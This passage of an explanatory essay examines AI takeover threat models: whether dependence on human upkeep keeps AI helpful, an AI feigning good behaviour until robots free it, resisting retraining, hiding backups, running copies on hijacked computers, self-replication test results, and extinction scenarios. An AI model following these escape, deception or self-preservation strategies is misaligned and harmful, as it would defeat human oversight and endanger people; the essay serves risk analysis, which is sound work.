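Here m is the number of copies that an unhelpful copy leaves in a normal round. The first part covers shocks and gets larger as more copies help, since humans then restore more of them. The second part covers normal rounds and gets smaller, since helping uses up resources. The best balance is

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(hA/hH)/r

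with any negative result counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1. If s = 0.5, r is zero and the formula doesn't apply, but the answer is simply that no copies help.

The first term, p/c, treats helping humans as insurance against disasters. Lineages help more when disasters are common or helping takes few resources. The second term is subtracted to account for human mistakes, since a copy that gets repairs without helping has less reason to help. The third is subtracted to account for self-repair, which gives copies another way to recover from disasters.

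Suppose shocks come in 2% of rounds and helping uses 10% of a copy's resources, so p = 0.02 and c = 0.10. With perfect targeting and no self-repair, the share is 0.02/0.10 = 0.20. If the lineage can repair itself 10% as well as humans can, the share falls to 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.10, or about 0.10.

| Targeting accuracy (s) | Self-repair compared with human repair (hA/hH) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
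| 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| 1 | about 20% | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0 |

The first row should worry anyone who finds Butler reassuring. Four-fifths of this lineage's copies do nothing for us, even though the lineage would die at the first shock without us and we never reward the wrong copy. The third row is worse, because selection stops favouring helpfulness once AI is a fifth as good at repairs as we are.

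These numbers also apply only if each copy acts independently, so that a lineage can have both helpful and unhelpful copies. If all the copies acted alike, the lineage would be entirely helpful or entirely unhelpful. Under Lo and Zhao's condition for this case, with the same p and c and perfect targeting, self-repair at only about 0.6% of human capacity would be enough to make the whole lineage unhelpful. Real systems are somewhere between these extremes, though copies can act together, as the 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did.

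The model is more hopeful if humans regularly reward helpful AI, which works far better than threatening to withhold repairs after a rare accident. Suppose that humans, besides repairing helpful AI after disasters, also reward copies in normal rounds with the same accuracy s, and let B be the reward as a fraction of what a copy normally earns. If r × B is at least c, the reward makes up for what a copy loses by helping, and selection favours lineages in which every copy helps. With 90% accuracy and c = 0.10, a reward of 12.5% is enough.

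Punishment is harder to get right. Humans could restrict copies that they judged unhelpful, but they would misjudge some, and a copy might lose less by looking helpful or escaping than by being helpful. In an example from Lo and Zhao, helping reduces a copy's offspring by 10%, faking helpfulness by 15%, and escaping by 20%, and humans misjudge copies 10% of the time. Helpful copies have the most offspring only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a punished copy's offspring. If the penalty is lighter, a copy does better by being unhelpful and accepting the punishment. If it is heavier, a copy does better by faking helpfulness, because helpful copies are sometimes punished by mistake.

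### How dependence wears away

In the model, AI need not stay dependent on human upkeep. An AI lineage can put resources into its own repair capacity instead of into helping humans. Once this gives it more protection for the same resources, selection abruptly eliminates helpfulness.

Growth in the AI population alone can have the same effect. Suppose humans have a fixed number of repair crews. If the AI population doubles, each copy gets half as much human repair, so self-repair that was 10% as good as ours becomes 20% as good without any improvement in technology. In the example above, with perfect targeting, that doubling cuts the helpful share from 0.10 to almost zero.

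Humans may also stop checking which AIs have behaved well, because checking takes effort and everyone enjoys the benefits whether or not they check. Lo and Zhao find that if the benefits are shared equally, selection among humans eliminates the people who check.

To see whether humans survive, they add a rule for the human population. It grows at some rate by itself, helpful AI activity speeds up that growth, and self-directed activity slows it. Both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to humans, so humans need the helpful share to stay above some minimum. That minimum is one half if an unhelpful copy does as much harm as a helpful copy does good and AI's influence has no ceiling. The helpful share in the best row of the table is 0.20, well below that.

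In the model, an AI that can't repair itself at all can't drive the human population to zero, provided its influence has a ceiling. As humans decline, they can repair less, so the next shocks destroy more of the AI. With less AI, the harm shrinks and humans can recover. This is like foxes that eat most of the rabbits and then starve. But most humans could still die, and the modeled population can recover even from a tiny fraction of one person, when a real population would already be extinct.

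An AI that can repair itself well enough to outgrow us without our help may wipe us out. As the human population shrinks, people can do less repair, so the AI has less reason to help them and the population shrinks further. The loop can also run in reverse, with a growing population doing more repair and so attracting more help. In one simulated setting, Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 histories that had the same starting point and differed only in the random timing of shocks. Humans survived in 52% of them. Lo and Zhao show one history of each outcome. Five shocks hit during the first human generation in the one where humans survived, compared with one shock in the other, and the AI's breakdowns gave the human population time to grow.

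The 52% comes from one choice of inputs, and other choices give very different results. Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of inputs in which AI had no self-repair. The AI was helpful enough for humans to survive in only 2.4% of them. Adding a reward of 20% in normal rounds raised this to 36%. They warn that nobody has good estimates of the inputs, so these percentages reflect the ranges they picked and not our chances of survival.

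### What a planning AI would do

Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed AI activity lowers human population growth, rather than deriving this effect from food, wages or pollution. In their model, enough of this activity leads to extinction. The assumption is a fair way to study the feedback between two populations, but it provides no evidence that such activity would reduce human numbers. An AI that merely ignored us might have no effect on births and deaths.

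Selection is also slow. In three simulated cases, the AI population typically needed between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to the behaviour that selection favours. At 25 to 30 years a generation, that is about 300 to 1,350 years. Even Lee expects AI to become self-sufficient sooner than that, so AI would probably stop depending on humans before selection had adapted it to that dependence.

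An AI that can plan could learn that it relies on us by reading about power stations, without centuries of selection. If its goals conflicted with ours, it could then behave well while it needed human repairs, help build robots to take over that work, and turn on us once they could do it. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that capable systems might anticipate selection in this way, but they leave that possibility out of their model. A friendly AI and a hostile one waiting for its chance would act alike while they depended on us, so good behaviour during that time is weak evidence of what an AI will do later.

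Waiting has risks for the AI too. Developers might discover its plans, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. If the chance of that were 20% a year, the AI would have only an 11% chance of lasting ten years (0.8¹⁰), and about one chance in 70,000 of lasting the fifty years that Lee expects. A model that developers plan to retire next spring would have reason to wait for the robots only if it expected its successors to share its goals. A long period of dependence therefore gives us both time to prepare and many chances to catch a misaligned system before it can do without us.

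But the same pressure might lead an AI to take control early and keep humans working for it. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take control of the world and hold it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks. In her conversation with Lee, she describes people who wear cameras and earpieces and do exactly as an AI tells them. They wouldn't need to know how to make a chip, because the AI would supply that knowledge. Lee agrees that an AI could in theory run a society this way a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't accept it.

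Whether people could refuse to maintain an AI depends on how many of them it needs. Cotra finds it plausible that a few thousand could eventually be enough if millions of robots did the rest. An AI could bribe or threaten that many people fairly easily. Lee thinks it would take perhaps tens of millions, because the work is scattered across the world's mines, forests and cable routes. That many people could bring the system down by going on strike. But even 50 million workers would be only about 0.6% of the world's population. They would also need farmers, doctors and families, but the AI would still have no practical use for most of humanity.

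Dependence also deters only an AI that cares about the future and understands its own supply chain. An AI that only wants to finish one task by Friday loses nothing if the power fails a month later. Another might release something lethal because it wrongly believes its robots could replace human workers. But an AI that plans far ahead and judges its situation correctly has a strong reason not to kill everyone while it needs people to run the mines, chip factories and power stations.

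An AI that depends on human upkeep would have to reduce that dependence before it could safely do without us. Some of the steps would be hard to hide, and Cotra suggests watching for them. For example, an AI would deserve a close look if it kept steering its company's money towards robot factories, or kept collecting knowledge about chip making that its work didn't require.

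## The argument that machine needs would make Earth uninhabitable

The researcher and philosopher Forrest Landry argues that if AI systems could run their own mines, chip factories and power stations, humans would eventually die out, even if the systems had goals we approve of and nobody, including the AI, wanted this to happen. His thesis is called substrate-needs convergence.

Landry's supporters make claims of different strengths. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a series of posts on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues that in principle no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with biological life, so the only safe course is not to build one. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, the summary that opens the series, claims only that the argument's nine steps are plausible. Remmelt Ellen, who learned the argument from Landry and has written several plainer versions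 of it, defends the stronger claim.

### How the argument runs

The nine steps reduce to six:

1. Machines that maintain themselves keep changing. They replace worn parts, learn new code and connect old components in new ways.
2. No system can foresee every effect of these changes. Its sensors pick up only part of what happens, and any model it uses has to be simpler than the world.
3. Some changes happen to help the parts that carry them to last longer, grow or get copied. Those parts become more common, whether or not they serve the AI's original goals.
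4. The AI can't detect and correct enough of these changes to stop the drift.
5. Hardware needs conditions that harm living cells, so parts that bring about more of those conditions do better.
6. Over a long period, the environment therefore leaves the range in which humans can survive.

Landry thinks of the AI as a population of parts rather than a single mind. For example, a well-meaning AI might run 10,000 chip factories. After a routine repair, a few of them clean their wafers with a slightly different solvent and vent the fumes. Those factories produce more working chips, so the AI copies their layout when it builds new ones. It never decided to put the solvent in the air, and it may have no sensor for it. Over the following centuries, the same thing happens with a coolant, a metal dust and thousands of other substances.

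*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* compares this to cancer. The immune system destroys most cancerous cells, but a few escape and kill the patient. The post leaves open whether an AI would police its parts better than a body does.

Few people would deny that machines change, that some effects are unforeseeable, or that whatever gets copied most becomes most common. The two disputed claims are that control must fail and that the conditions hardware needs are harmful to humans outside factories as well as inside them.

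### A danger without a plan

Instrumental convergence depends on an AI reasoning about what it needs to reach its goals. Omohundro's chess robot, for example, protects its power supply because it has worked out that it can't win games without electricity. Substrate-needs convergence has a similar name, but in Landry's argument it doesn't require any such reasoning. Ellen compares it to the evolution of flight, in which hair-like growths on small dinosaurs' front legs eventually became feathers without any dinosaur trying to fly.

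This is why Landry thinks that giving an AI good goals isn't enough. Most alignment researchers try to make an AI want things that people can live with. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* adds the requirement that a system that starts out safe must stay safe at a large scale and over the long run. Lo and Zhao's model, by contrast, dealt mainly with AIs that still needed humans to repair them.

Humans have also built a lot of dirty industry without making the Earth unliveable. The post attributes this to the harm pollution does to us, which gives us a reason to stop that machines would lack. This seems right for an AI that ignores people, but one that cared about people would have a reason to stop when pollution made them ill.

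### What machines need indoors and outdoors

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* treats the conflict between machine and biological needs as uncontroversial. Its example is silicon wafer production, which uses heat and chemicals that would kill a person. Manufacturers do grow silicon crystals from a melt at about 1,400°C, etch circuits with substances such as hydrofluoric acid, and use arsine, an extremely poisonous gas, to add arsenic to the silicon.

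Ellen explains the difference by comparing hardware to rock. A chip hardly reacts with its surroundings, so it keeps its shape across a wide range of temperatures and pressures, but making one requires a furnace. A body depends on continuous chemical reactions, which stop working properly if the body gets much too hot or too cold.

In the 1940s, the British scientist James Lovelock and a colleague tested how much heat human skin can stand by burning themselves, because they didn't want to burn rabbits. Lovelock reports in *Gaia's Fever* that a copper rod burned the skin in a minute at 50°C and in one second at 60°C, while five minutes of contact below 50°C did nothing. Electronic life could in theory stand perhaps 200°C, according to *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), which reprints part of his book *Novacene*.

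| | Making chips | Running chips | Human life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | about 1,400°C in the furnace, room temperature in the hall | usually 18–27°C for the air entering a server | a body temperature near 37°C |
| Humidity | moderate and very steady | moderate, since damp corrodes metal and dry air lets static build up | a wide range, but damp heat stops sweat from cooling the body |
| Oxygen | harmful in some steps | unnecessary, and it slowly corrodes metal | about 21% of the air, and people may faint at half that |
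| Chemicals | acids and poisonous gases | few | tiny amounts of some of these gases can kill |

The deadly conditions in the table exist inside sealed equipment. Technicians walk past the furnaces in a hall kept at room temperature, and a server room is comfortable enough to work in. The wafer example therefore shows that machines need some places that would kill us, as a bakery needs a hot oven, but not that they need the whole planet to be like that.

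Machines might still gain a little from a different climate, since cold air would make cooling cheaper and drier air with less oxygen would reduce rust. But sealing a building is far easier than changing the atmosphere. A manufacturer who needs an oxygen-free space can fill a box with nitrogen in minutes. The atmosphere contains roughly 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up somewhat less than 40 billion tonnes a year, so removing all of it at that rate would take more than 30,000 years.

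Selection wouldn't favour a machine that tried to change the atmosphere either. Landry's mechanism can spread a change that gives the part carrying it an advantage over others, but removing oxygen from the air would reduce rust for every machine equally. A factory that used its own energy to do this would fall behind rivals that used theirs to make more chips.

Waste is different, because dumping it saves the polluter money and harms everyone else. It can also transform a planet. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, points out that oxygen was once a waste product. The first organisms that split water with sunlight released it into a world where it was harmful. They changed the atmosphere without planning to, and biologists think that many organisms that couldn't tolerate oxygen died out. Others survive in mud and in our guts.

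This is probably the best evidence for Landry's thesis, because it shows that selection can make a whole planet unsuitable for its earlier inhabitants. However, the organisms that caused the change couldn't measure the air or decide to stop.

### Could an AI keep its own parts in check?

Natural selection needs variation, so some critics propose to remove the variation. Computers can already store several copies of each bit and restore whatever value most of the copies hold. Suppose each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping between checks, and the copies fail independently. With 2k + 1 copies, the chance that a majority flips is about

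C(2k + 1, k + 1) × (10⁻⁶)ᵏ⁺¹

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Three copies give a failure chance of 3 in a trillion. Thirteen copies give about 1.7 × 10⁻³⁹. With 13 copies, an AI could store a billion billion bits, check them every second for a billion years, and face only about a 1 in 18,000 chance of a single uncorrected error.

Landry's supporters accept that error correction works for bits. They reply that it depends on having a correct value to restore, and nobody has one for a healthy economy. They add that an AI that learns has to change its own code, so it can't treat every change as an error. This is a good reply because error correction could preserve an AI's written goals almost perfectly without helping it detect that a new solvent was harming people.

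So there will be some variation among the machines. That doesn't mean the harmful kinds must spread. Let s be the yearly growth advantage of parts with some harmful feature, and d the fraction of them that the AI finds and removes each year. They spread only if

(1 + s) × (1 − d) > 1

If the advantage is 5%, removing 5% of them a year is enough to make them die out, so control can work even when it is very incomplete.

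Ellen's best counterargument is that checking is a kind of selection. The AI removes the parts it can detect and leaves the rest, much as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. For an undetectable feature, d is zero, so even a slight advantage lets it spread.

If a change were killing everyone, its cause might stay hidden for a long time, but people would notice the deaths. In the early 1970s, Lovelock used a detector he had invented to show that chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were present in the air over Antarctica. Other scientists soon found that these industrial chemicals, though not designed to do so, destroy the ozone that shields us from ultraviolet light. Governments then agreed to cut emissions, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

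Ellen objects that measuring temperature and pressure isn't enough, because bodies depend on many other conditions. That's true, but an AI that cared about people could also monitor their health. Rising rates of illness would show that something was wrong before anyone knew which substance was responsible. A slow poison could still do great harm before anyone traced it, and an AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to monitor their health.

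### One system or many

Another objection is that a single AI in charge of all the machines could restrain them. It could run factories well below their limits, maintain backups, and put its heaviest industry on uninhabited planets. Its own decisions, rather than natural selection, would then determine which parts it built. In *Novacene*, Lovelock similarly expected faster "intentional selection" to replace natural selection, and new electronic beings to correct errors as soon as they found them.

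A commenter replying under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* uses the aircraft maker Boeing to show how control fails. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have stopped a door from coming off an airliner in flight, and two earlier fatal crashes to learn from. The door still came off, which the commenter attributes to small oversights that added up. The commenter concedes that control usually works for most kinds of problem, but believes there will always be some detail that nobody thought to check.

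The Boeing case shows that careful organisations make mistakes, but not that mistakes must accumulate until they kill everyone. Air travel remains very safe despite such failures. An aircraft door can also come off in a second, while a planet's atmosphere changes slowly enough for a careful system to notice and try something else.

The objection holds only if there is one AI, or a group that can enforce common rules. If many AIs compete, one that spends resources filtering its fumes may fall behind one that doesn't. Landry's supporters say their argument covers both cases, but it is much stronger if AIs compete. Even competitors sometimes agree on rules and punish those who break them, as governments did with CFCs.

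A critic of Ellen's cites India, where the Hindu majority has declined to eat cattle for thousands of years despite their value as meat. Ellen replies that cows need much the same environment as humans, and that almost every part of a population of self-sufficient machines would have to show restraint, because any parts that didn't could keep growing. His second point is stronger, but not every part would need to restrain itself if a system removed those that didn't.

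One objection is that an aligned AI could see the problem coming and shut itself down. One of the thesis's supporters answers that it might notice too late. By then, some parts could be hard to switch off, and they would take over the space left by the parts that did shut down. That risk is real for an AI already running the world's factories, but an AI that foresaw the problem while still in a laboratory could warn its developers.

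### Impossible, or only difficult?

*On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a layman's summary of Landry's dialogue *No People as Pets*, says that long-term alignment is strictly impossible. This claim requires a proof that control must fail, which *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* leaves out of scope. When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply explained why outsiders would find the reasoning unfamiliar and asked them for patience.

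The post offers the intuition that an AI's effects on the world may be more like three bodies orbiting one another than like a gas. Engineers can predict a gas's pressure without following every molecule, because the molecules' movements average out. With three orbiting bodies, a tiny error in their starting positions grows until the forecast is useless.

Many unpredictable systems are still easy to control. A thermostat can keep a bedroom at 20°C without forecasting the weather, because it corrects errors as they arise. Ellen is right that selection works on far more effects than any controller can track. To prove that control is impossible, he would also need to show that some of the effects a controller can't track are deadly to humans, that selection favours them, and that nobody could reverse the damage once it became visible. The published versions argue for these claims but don't establish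 them.

Ellen answers that even practical difficulty would justify restricting AI development. That may well be true, but it's a weaker claim, and it leaves room for research that makes the problem easier.

Critics also ask how long the process would take, since a danger that needs a billion years hardly matters to anyone alive. Ellen reports Landry's estimate that it would take less than 500 years to cause extinction across the whole ecosystem. He gives four reasons for such speed:

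- Machines would start with working code and factories, while life began from nothing.
- They can copy code quickly and exactly.
- They can build new hardware in days or months, while humans take decades to grow up.
- The Earth is a long way from the conditions they would favour, so they would have more to change.

These reasons suggest that machine evolution would be faster than ours, but they don't lead to any particular number of years. A simple calculation shows how much the answer can vary. If a harmful feature starts in one part in a billion and has a yearly growth advantage s, the time until half of all parts have it is about

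ln(1 billion) / ln(1 + s)

That comes to about 425 years for a 5% advantage, 2,080 years for 1% and 20,700 years for 0.1%. Nobody knows which of these is realistic, or whether such a feature would exist at all. Even after the feature spread, the environment might take much longer to become deadly. Landry's figure is possible but conjectural.

### Lovelock's case for a shared planet

Lovelock came to a happier conclusion from similar facts. He was best known for the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth habitable. In *Novacene*, published in 2019, he predicted that AI would give rise to electronic beings, which he called cyborgs, that would design themselves and think thousands of times faster than we do. He thought they would protect the living world for their own sake:

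1. The Sun is slowly getting hotter.
2. Living things keep the Earth cool, mainly by removing carbon dioxide from the air.
3. If the oceans got too hot, they would fill the air with water vapour, which traps more heat and evaporates more water.
4. Above about 50°C, the planet would become too corrosive even for machines that could stand 200°C elsewhere.
5. The cyborgs would therefore want to keep the Earth cool, and would see that organic life is the means available.

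He concluded that a war between humans and machines was highly unlikely. In the NZ Herald, he illustrated how life cools its surroundings with the example of a conifer, which stays cooler than a slate roof on a hot day because it evaporates water.

Unlike the wafer example, this argument concerns something machines would need outdoors. A company can seal a factory against dust, but the factory still has to get rid of its heat, which gets harder as the outside air warms. A large machine industry would also add heat, as the earlier estimate of waste heat showed. Lovelock therefore has a better case for a shared need than Landry's supporters have for a planet-wide conflict of needs.

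But a shared upper limit doesn't mean that humans and Lovelock's cyborgs would be comfortable at the same temperatures. The Earth's average surface temperature is about 15°C, and Lovelock puts the limit for any kind of life on an ocean planet at an average of 47°C. He also describes 47°C on a summer day in Baghdad as close to what humans can bear. If the Earth's average were 40°C, many summer days would be hotter than 47°C, and most humans would probably be dead, though his cyborgs could still function.

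Even land plants might survive heat that people could not, so cyborgs could keep the organisms that cool the planet without keeping it cool enough for people. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes a paper that sets the upper limit for land plants at 338 kelvin (65°C), based on a grass that grows on geothermally heated ground with the help of a fungus.

The cyborgs also have no obvious need for humans, since plants and plankton take in carbon dioxide without human help. The reviewer in the London Review of Books wonders whether the cyborgs would keep us out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. She reports that scientists widely accept that living things shape the climate, but many reject the stronger idea that life regulates it for its own benefit. Andrew Watson, who built the best-known model of such regulation with Lovelock, later distanced himself from the idea.

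Machines might not need plants either. According to Euronews (2019), Lovelock thought that cyborgs might cover large areas with mirrors to reflect the Sun's heat. If each square metre of mirror sent an extra 100 watts back into space, cooling the Earth by one degree would take about 6.7 million square kilometres of mirrors, or 4.5% of the world's land. Nothing could grow under them, and building them would be an enormous project, though not obviously beyond a superintelligence.

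The Sun's warming isn't urgent either. Its output has risen by about 20% over 3.5 billion years, an average of 0.000003% per 500 years, the time Landry allows for our extinction. Losing the plants would affect the climate sooner, because carbon dioxide would build up, but machines could prepare for that.

Lovelock didn't expect the partnership to last. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he writes that the machines will need the organic world "initially at least". In the extract in *James Lovelock at 100*, he calls oxygen a nuisance to them, says the Earth has far too much water for them, and suggests they might move to Mars. If they stayed, he thought organic life would probably die eventually. Powell's *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth’s Future* also describes cooperation at first, then a planet remade for synthetic life and quite possibly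 deadly to us.

Lovelock and Landry therefore disagree less about the distant future than about what would happen on the way there. Neither gives a good reason to think that hardware alone would determine the outcome. Machines can keep their furnaces and acids indoors, and they can operate outdoors in today's climate as well as in climates that would kill us. If they were indifferent to us and nobody could make them clean up their waste, outdoor conditions could easily become deadly to humans. An AI that cared about people and controlled its own factories would have a reason to prevent this and many years to do it.

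## What digital hardware gives each side in a conflict

If an AI's goals conflict with ours, hardware matters more to who wins than it did to any of the earlier questions. Developers can copy software in minutes, speed it up and edit it, none of which anyone can do to a person. An AI with access to its own files could do the same. But the software also needs data centers and a lot of electricity, which gives humans ways to stop it that they wouldn't have against other people.

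*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) describes the advantages digital minds could have through better hardware, self-improvement and cooperation. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) discusses many of the same properties but focuses on what we would owe such minds. Both papers concern hypothetical systems, so their numbers are best read as rough guides.

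### Copies and backups

Producing a human worker takes nine months of pregnancy and about two decades of upbringing, and Sotala puts the cost of the first 18 years in the United States at $216,000 to $252,000. Copying a digital worker requires a file transfer and a computer to run the copy on. A model with a trillion weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), at two bytes each, would take about 27 minutes to transfer over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. If every copy made another copy at that rate, one would become 1,024 in under five hours.

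Each of those copies would need hardware, which is the real limit. Sotala estimated how many copies an AI could run on hijacked home computers. He assumed that it could take over no more machines than the best criminals of his day, about 350,000, and that each would be 100 times as powerful as a computer of 2012. His figures imply a network that does about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ calculations a second. If one mind needs 10¹³, the network can run

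1.2 × 10¹⁷ / 10¹³ = 12,000 copies

How many minds the 350,000 machines could run depends almost entirely on how much computing a mind needs. Sotala also cites 10¹⁸ calculations a second as the low end of a range for simulating a human brain, and at that level all the machines together couldn't run one mind in real time. The strongest models today also need specialised chips with very fast links between them, which home computers lack. An escaped AI would therefore probably look for servers in data centres, which have fewer owners and are better guarded.

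Backups make an AI harder to destroy. Suppose an AI has hidden some backups, and humans have a 90% chance of finding each one. Their chance of finding all of them would be about 12% if there were 20, and about 0.5% if there were 50. This assumes that the searches are independent. If the AI rented all its storage through one account, finding the first backup could lead investigators to the rest. A backup also does nothing until a person or a program loads it onto suitable hardware.

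### Hinton's contrast

Copies of a digital model can also pool what they learn. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton explains this by contrasting two kinds of computing.

Manufacturers build digital chips so precisely that the same weights give the same results on any of them. This takes a lot of energy, but if one machine breaks, someone can load the model's weights onto another, so Hinton calls such a model immortal. An analogue computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own circuits, as a brain does, but what it learned would work only on those circuits and would be lost when they failed. Hinton calls this kind of computation mortal.

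Because digital copies are identical, they can learn together:

1. A thousand machines start with the same weights.
2. Each works through different data and calculates how much to change every weight to do better.
3. The machines average their proposed changes.
4. They all apply the average, so they have the same weights again, and each has learned something from all thousand sets of data.

Copies of a digital model can share what they learn by averaging their changes to each weight. If one of two copies would raise a weight by 0.03 and the other would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. This works because a given weight does the same job in both copies. Two brains are wired differently, so applying one brain's changes to the other wouldn't improve it. People have to teach each other instead, with the student trying to reproduce what the teacher does. Hinton calls education "a slow and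 painful process". An analogue computer would also have to pass on its knowledge by teaching.

Hinton says chatbots such as GPT-4 and Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person because their copies pool what they learn. His claim is about how much they learn, but children still learn to talk from far fewer words than a language model needs.

With pooling, if one copy learned to get past a defence during a conflict, every other copy could soon do the same. But the copies would need fast connections, because without compression each round of averaging means sending a set of changes about as large as the model. Sending two terabytes over a 100-megabit home connection takes about 44 hours, so copies scattered across stolen machines would learn together far more slowly than copies in one data centre. They could still send each other written notes, as the agents in the Hugging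 Face attack did, but human conspirators can do that too.

Digital intelligences are immortal and didn't evolve, which Hinton thinks should make them less susceptible to religion and war. But he thinks we probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. He therefore thinks the most urgent question in AI research is how to make sure such systems never want control.

### Speed

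Shulman and Bostrom note that computer chips run at billions of cycles a second, millions of times the firing rate of human neurons. They infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could probably think at least thousands of times faster than people do. Clock speed alone doesn't establish that speedup, because a model performs an enormous number of calculations for each word. Today's chatbots typically write a few dozen words a second, perhaps 10 to 20 times as fast as people talk.

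Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster gains more than a month of thinking time every year. But Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that doubling a mind's speed would initially take close to twice the hardware. An AI with enough chips to run 1,000 copies at ordinary speed could instead run one copy about 1,000 times as fast.

Physical work also limits what fast thinking can achieve. Sotala uses a formula called Amdahl's law to show how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of its work can be divided among them. The same formula applies to a project that is part thinking and part waiting for the physical world. If f is the share of the time that people would spend thinking, and the AI thinks n times as fast, the project as a whole goes faster by a factor of

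1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

An AI that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would finish a project only about twice as fast if half the work consisted of pouring concrete and waiting for deliveries. It would finish about 10 times as fast if a tenth of the work were physical, and about 500 times as fast if only a thousandth were. Speed would therefore help an AI most with hacking and planning, and least with building factories.

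Humans would also need time to work out what was happening. In an exercise from the research organisation RAND's *Infinite Potential* series, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, set about a week later, that the scenario's attackers were uncontrolled AI agents with no known motive. One of their main needs was to establish who was responsible. In a week, a mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a person would have about 19 years of thinking time.

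### Editing its own code

A digital mind could improve itself by experiment. Sotala imagines it making thousands or even millions of copies, changing each one slightly, testing them all for a long time and deleting those that did worse. It could also save a copy of itself in a rested and motivated state and return to it whenever its work began to suffer.

Better algorithms can speed up a computation more than better hardware can. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This is one hand-picked example, and most programs can't be improved that much. Still, it shows how an AI could become much more capable without acquiring new chips.

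Self-editing is risky for the AI too. Sotala warns that a mind might alter itself so that it only seems to achieve its goals, and then have no wish to undo the change. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* argues that a misaligned AI designing its own successor would have to solve the alignment problem in secret, or the successor might not share its goals. If it judged this too dangerous, it might try to escape without building a successor. An AI that found its successors as hard to control as we find AI would therefore improve itself more slowly than one would expect from the lists of digital advantages.

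### Could an AI spread by itself?

An AI that stays on its developer's servers can't easily use copies of itself against the developer. It would first have to get copies onto computers that nobody is watching. RepliBench, a set of tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests models on the skills this would take. The tasks cover obtaining money and computing power, taking a model's weights out of the system that holds them, installing the weights elsewhere, and keeping the new copies running.

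According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, models' success rates on its self-replication tests rose from under 5% to over 60% between 2023 and 2025. The tests ran in closed environments that simulated payment services and cloud providers where possible. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute as saying that models are "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", partly because they struggle to gain and keep access to new computing resources. The institute also had no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate.

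RepliBench separately tests the abilities a model would need to replicate by itself. The AI Security Institute says that a model that lacks any of them probably can't replicate, but that having them all wouldn't guarantee success. As a rough illustration, suppose replication takes four independent steps and a model has the same chance of success at each. If that chance is 5%, the model completes all four about six times in a million attempts, and if it is 60%, the model does so 13% of the time. A 12-fold rise in the chance of success at each step therefore raises the chance of replicating about 20,000-fold. These are not the institute's estimates, and real attempts would meet obstacles that the tests leave out. But with a 13% chance per attempt, a model that could make five attempts without anyone noticing would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

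The institute tested models from 2025, and agents have improved since then. Seven months after the report, the Hugging Face attack showed that agents could break into computers outside a test, though METR's explanation of their motive doesn't involve spreading.

### Weapons that don't harm the attacker

An army that spreads a disease may catch it. A government that ruins the harvest or the air will leave some of its own citizens hungry or sick, possibly including its leaders' families. These dangers don't deter every human attacker, but they are a large part of why even ruthless governments hesitate to use weapons they can't confine to the enemy.

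A digital AI doesn't directly face many of the physical dangers that humans do. Shulman and Bostrom note that a digital mind need not suffer from disease, pollution or bad weather, and it doesn't eat. An AI with no concern for people would therefore lack one of the strongest reasons human attackers have for restraint. It could use threats that are useless to human conquerors because they would leave the conquerors nowhere safe.

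Immunity to disease means a biological attack would not directly harm the AI, but it would still have other reasons to hold back. Until it is self-sufficient, killing the people who run the power stations would also stop its servers. Humans could also threaten to destroy its hardware in return. Immunity therefore matters most once the AI no longer needs humans and their threats no longer deter it.

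A RAND team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician studied whether AI could cause human extinction at all. Their starting hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Michael Vermeer, the scientist, describes the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

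The researchers concluded that nuclear war probably wouldn't cause extinction, even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. They considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though very difficult to carry out. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Some communities would also isolate themselves. Ordinary climate change wouldn't cause extinction, but deliberately releasing much stronger greenhouse gases could.

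Disease and heat can kill people without directly destroying chips, but a nuclear war would also wreck the power grids and factories an AI needs.

Vermeer says that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: an objective that involved causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating without human support. It would need the last because it would have to keep pursuing survivors after society collapsed. Vermeer's team thought someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, but that extinction would be immensely hard to cause and couldn't happen by accident.

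The claim about accidents applies to the threats the team studied, but not to industry run by machines that keeps growing until it overheats the planet, which could happen without any plan to kill people.

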